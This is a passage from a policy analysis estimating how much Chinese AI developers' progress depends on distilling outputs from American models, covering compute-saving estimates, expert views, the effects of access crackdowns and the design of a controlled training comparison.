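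CNAS argues that copying reliably speeds up followers. Copied examples help a model gain more from reinforcement learning, and that model can then write better data for the next round of pre-training, so the gains compound. CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher, Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. China also lacks a strong industry of firms that pay experts to write training data, which suggests that developers depend on American models to supply it. These points are good evidence that developers find copying useful, but they don't measure how useful.

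The closest thing to such a measurement is Epoch AI's estimate of the computing that distillation saves. Epoch AI compared training the Qwen models on R1's outputs with the ordinary pre-training that would have been needed to reach the same scores. The saving was several-fold on science questions but a factor of hundreds or more on mathematics. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because it depends so heavily on one kind of test. Using evidence from a broader range of tests, including results from OpenAI's small models, it guesses that distillation saves several-fold overall, probably not tenfold. It expects larger savings for a follower that wants only a few narrow skills. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and the evidence mixes savings in data, model size and computing, which are hard to convert into one another. Under the assumptions of the last example, the difference between a twofold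 and a fourfold saving is more than three months of lag, so an estimate of "several-fold" leaves the effect on lag quite uncertain.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation is useful but not crucial. In his view, a developer with no training pipeline for some skill can improve enormously by collecting a leader's outputs, which helps it catch up, but the advantage fades once several models have the skill, as has already happened with mathematics. He also sees paid access to a rival's model as a substitute for chips that is much easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled processors. He therefore thinks that limiting chip sales would slow Chinese developers far more than trying to stop distillation. He wrote this in February 2026, when the reported exchanges were a small fraction of what Anthropic later counted.

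Beren Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. He sees copied data mostly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which he thinks produces the real leaps in ability. A model needs some early successes to learn from, but a developer can also get them by sampling many attempts from its own model and training on the best, though this takes more computing power. Millidge says the usual bottlenecks are reliable scoring and varied practice environments that are hard to cheat, both of which a developer has to build itself. The experiments on R1 partly support him, because DeepSeek's large base model learned to reason without examples from a teacher. His claim is weaker for long coding tasks, where successes are rarer and harder to score. Anthropic's reports also describe rivals using Claude to write practice tasks and grade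 answers, so copying may ease those bottlenecks too.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly a follower could find a substitute for copying. Millidge points out that American developers learn from people instead, through companies that pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He thinks Chinese developers copy models because it is cheaper, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. A blogger who covers technology and China at Interconnected visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and agrees with CNAS that the country has no full data industry. But he thinks this is fairly easy to fix because the business is simple to enter, and he expects that a complete end to distillation would be only a temporary setback. He is probably right if building the industry takes six months, but if it takes three years, the difference between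 a temporary setback and real dependence matters much less to a leader.

Interconnected also argues that independent start-ups need distillation more than large technology companies, which have data from their other products. This would explain why Anthropic's February accusations named three start-ups, but Anthropic has since attributed by far its largest count to Alibaba.

A few models seem to have matched the systems they allegedly copied. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios built from real flaws that his team had found and kept secret, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the model it allegedly copied, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly did too. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM 5.1.

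This shows that a suspected copy isn't always worse than the original. It is weak evidence of how much copying contributed, because nobody has shown that GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6. Any skill in which it exceeds Opus 4.6 may have come from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning. The test was also narrow, with only ten scenarios. On AISI's 70 tests, Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 was only about level with Opus 4.6.

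Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks that without copying, the lag could almost double from the present three to six months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. An internal DeepSeek estimate was that the lag would be nine months if American developers blocked distillation completely, according to one source in a report by The Information, relayed in SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months, up from six to seven, but this assumes China couldn't follow American developers by any route.

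If these estimates are right, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, and all ways of following combined shorten it by about seven. That would leave surprisingly little for published methods, hired researchers and the knowledge that something can be done, which were enough for followers to catch up with AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2. Khan and DeepSeek also start from a shorter lag than most broad tests show. Any estimate of the lag without copying needs a date, because in the gap model from the previous section, a follower that depends on copying falls further behind every year after it stops copying.

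### What happened when access changed

Researchers can't run an experiment on the whole industry, but leaders have changed what rivals can see. A sudden change in followers' progress afterwards would help show how much of that progress comes from copying.

Hiding reasoning traces is the oldest such change. OpenAI hid o1's traces from launch, so there is no earlier period with visible traces to compare with. R1 still appeared four months later. Interconnects notes that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces, probably for fear of distillation. By then anyone could download R1 and read its full traces, so rivals lost only one of several sources of reasoning traces. Some rivals also reportedly found ways to recover hidden traces from American models.

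American developers limit help with hacking much more than help with web design, and K3 was at the frontier in web design but far behind in hacking. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. K3 would be expected to fall short in hacking if it had learned a good deal from American outputs, but Moonshot may equally have put less effort into that skill. Lebovic's results also count against a simple version of the distillation explanation, since two other Chinese models did very well at hacking.

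Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161. From the trend in Chinese scores, he expects a Chinese model to reach that level around March 2027, 11 months later, with a 90% interval of roughly nine to 14 months. That lag would be longer than usual, but it would be weak evidence that the restriction slowed rivals. Anthropic put the almost equally capable Fable 5 on sale in June, so rivals waited only about two months for outputs of similar quality. Mythos Preview was also well above the previous American trend, and a follower would take longer to match such a jump whether or not it could copy the model.

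ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, Hindustan Times reports. He argued that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake, and he acknowledged that going without it was causing ByteDance to fall behind. A founder has little reason to invent such a disadvantage, so this is some of the best evidence that copying matters. But it is one company's judgement, and there is no figure for how far ByteDance fell behind. ByteDance also earns money elsewhere, so it can tolerate weaker models for a while and may be accepting a slower pace in other ways too.

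The largest change came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Anthropic says its new measures cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%, but may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. It now also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. According to SBS, Chinese developers report that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model, and staff at Chinese companies say extracting full reasoning is becoming almost impossible.

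Better safeguards against distillation may have hurt at least one developer. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed those safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

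Other changes at about the same time make the delay hard to interpret. The US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, and the same person thought it could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Followers also found other models to copy. After the crackdown, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly used GPT-6 Astra's outputs extensively for models they released in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Moonshot says one of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Astra on a programming test, but *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the two companies' results.

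A follower that has to collect much less data won't necessarily lose much ability, because it will presumably drop its least useful requests first.

Timing could eventually separate the effects of chip limits from those of defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation should be felt sooner, because they affect the post-training behind smaller, intermediate releases. Limits on computing should mainly hold back the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. So far the pattern looks more like a shortage of chips than of outputs to train on. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, on 23 November, while the much larger GLM-5.5 is late. But Zhipu may have collected the outputs behind GLM-5.4 before the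 crackdown, and a release date doesn't show how good a model is. Scores on held-out tests for the intermediate models of early 2027 would be better evidence.

### Training the same model twice

The decisive test of how much copying contributes would compare two copies of a follower's base model, only one of them trained on a rival's outputs. CNAS points out that outsiders can't get the base model, the follower's own data or the rival outputs it collected, and that the training would be very expensive.

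The result would depend on what the second model gets in place of the rival's outputs. If it gets nothing, the test measures how much those outputs add to everything else. But a real follower without access to them would spend the money and time on something else, such as human experts, outputs from open-weight models or more reinforcement learning. A fairer test of dependence would give the second model the best of these substitutes at the same total cost. CNAS and Millidge could both be right if copied outputs add a lot compared with nothing but rather little compared with the best substitute.

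Suppose that, after reinforcement learning, the model trained on the rival's outputs scored 3 points higher on a broad index such as the ECI than the model trained without them. If scores rise by 15 points a year, copying would have gained that model 2.4 months. To measure the compounding that CNAS describes, the testers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations, with each model helping to produce its successor's training data.

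Smaller versions of the comparison are affordable, and CNAS recommends them as reference points, though it warns that the results may not carry over to large models or to newer ways of using a rival's outputs. A teacher model that grades work 10,000 tokens long may help much more or much less with work 10 million tokens long. Followers are best placed to run the full comparison because they already have the models and the data, but they would gain little from publishing a result that showed a large benefit from copying.
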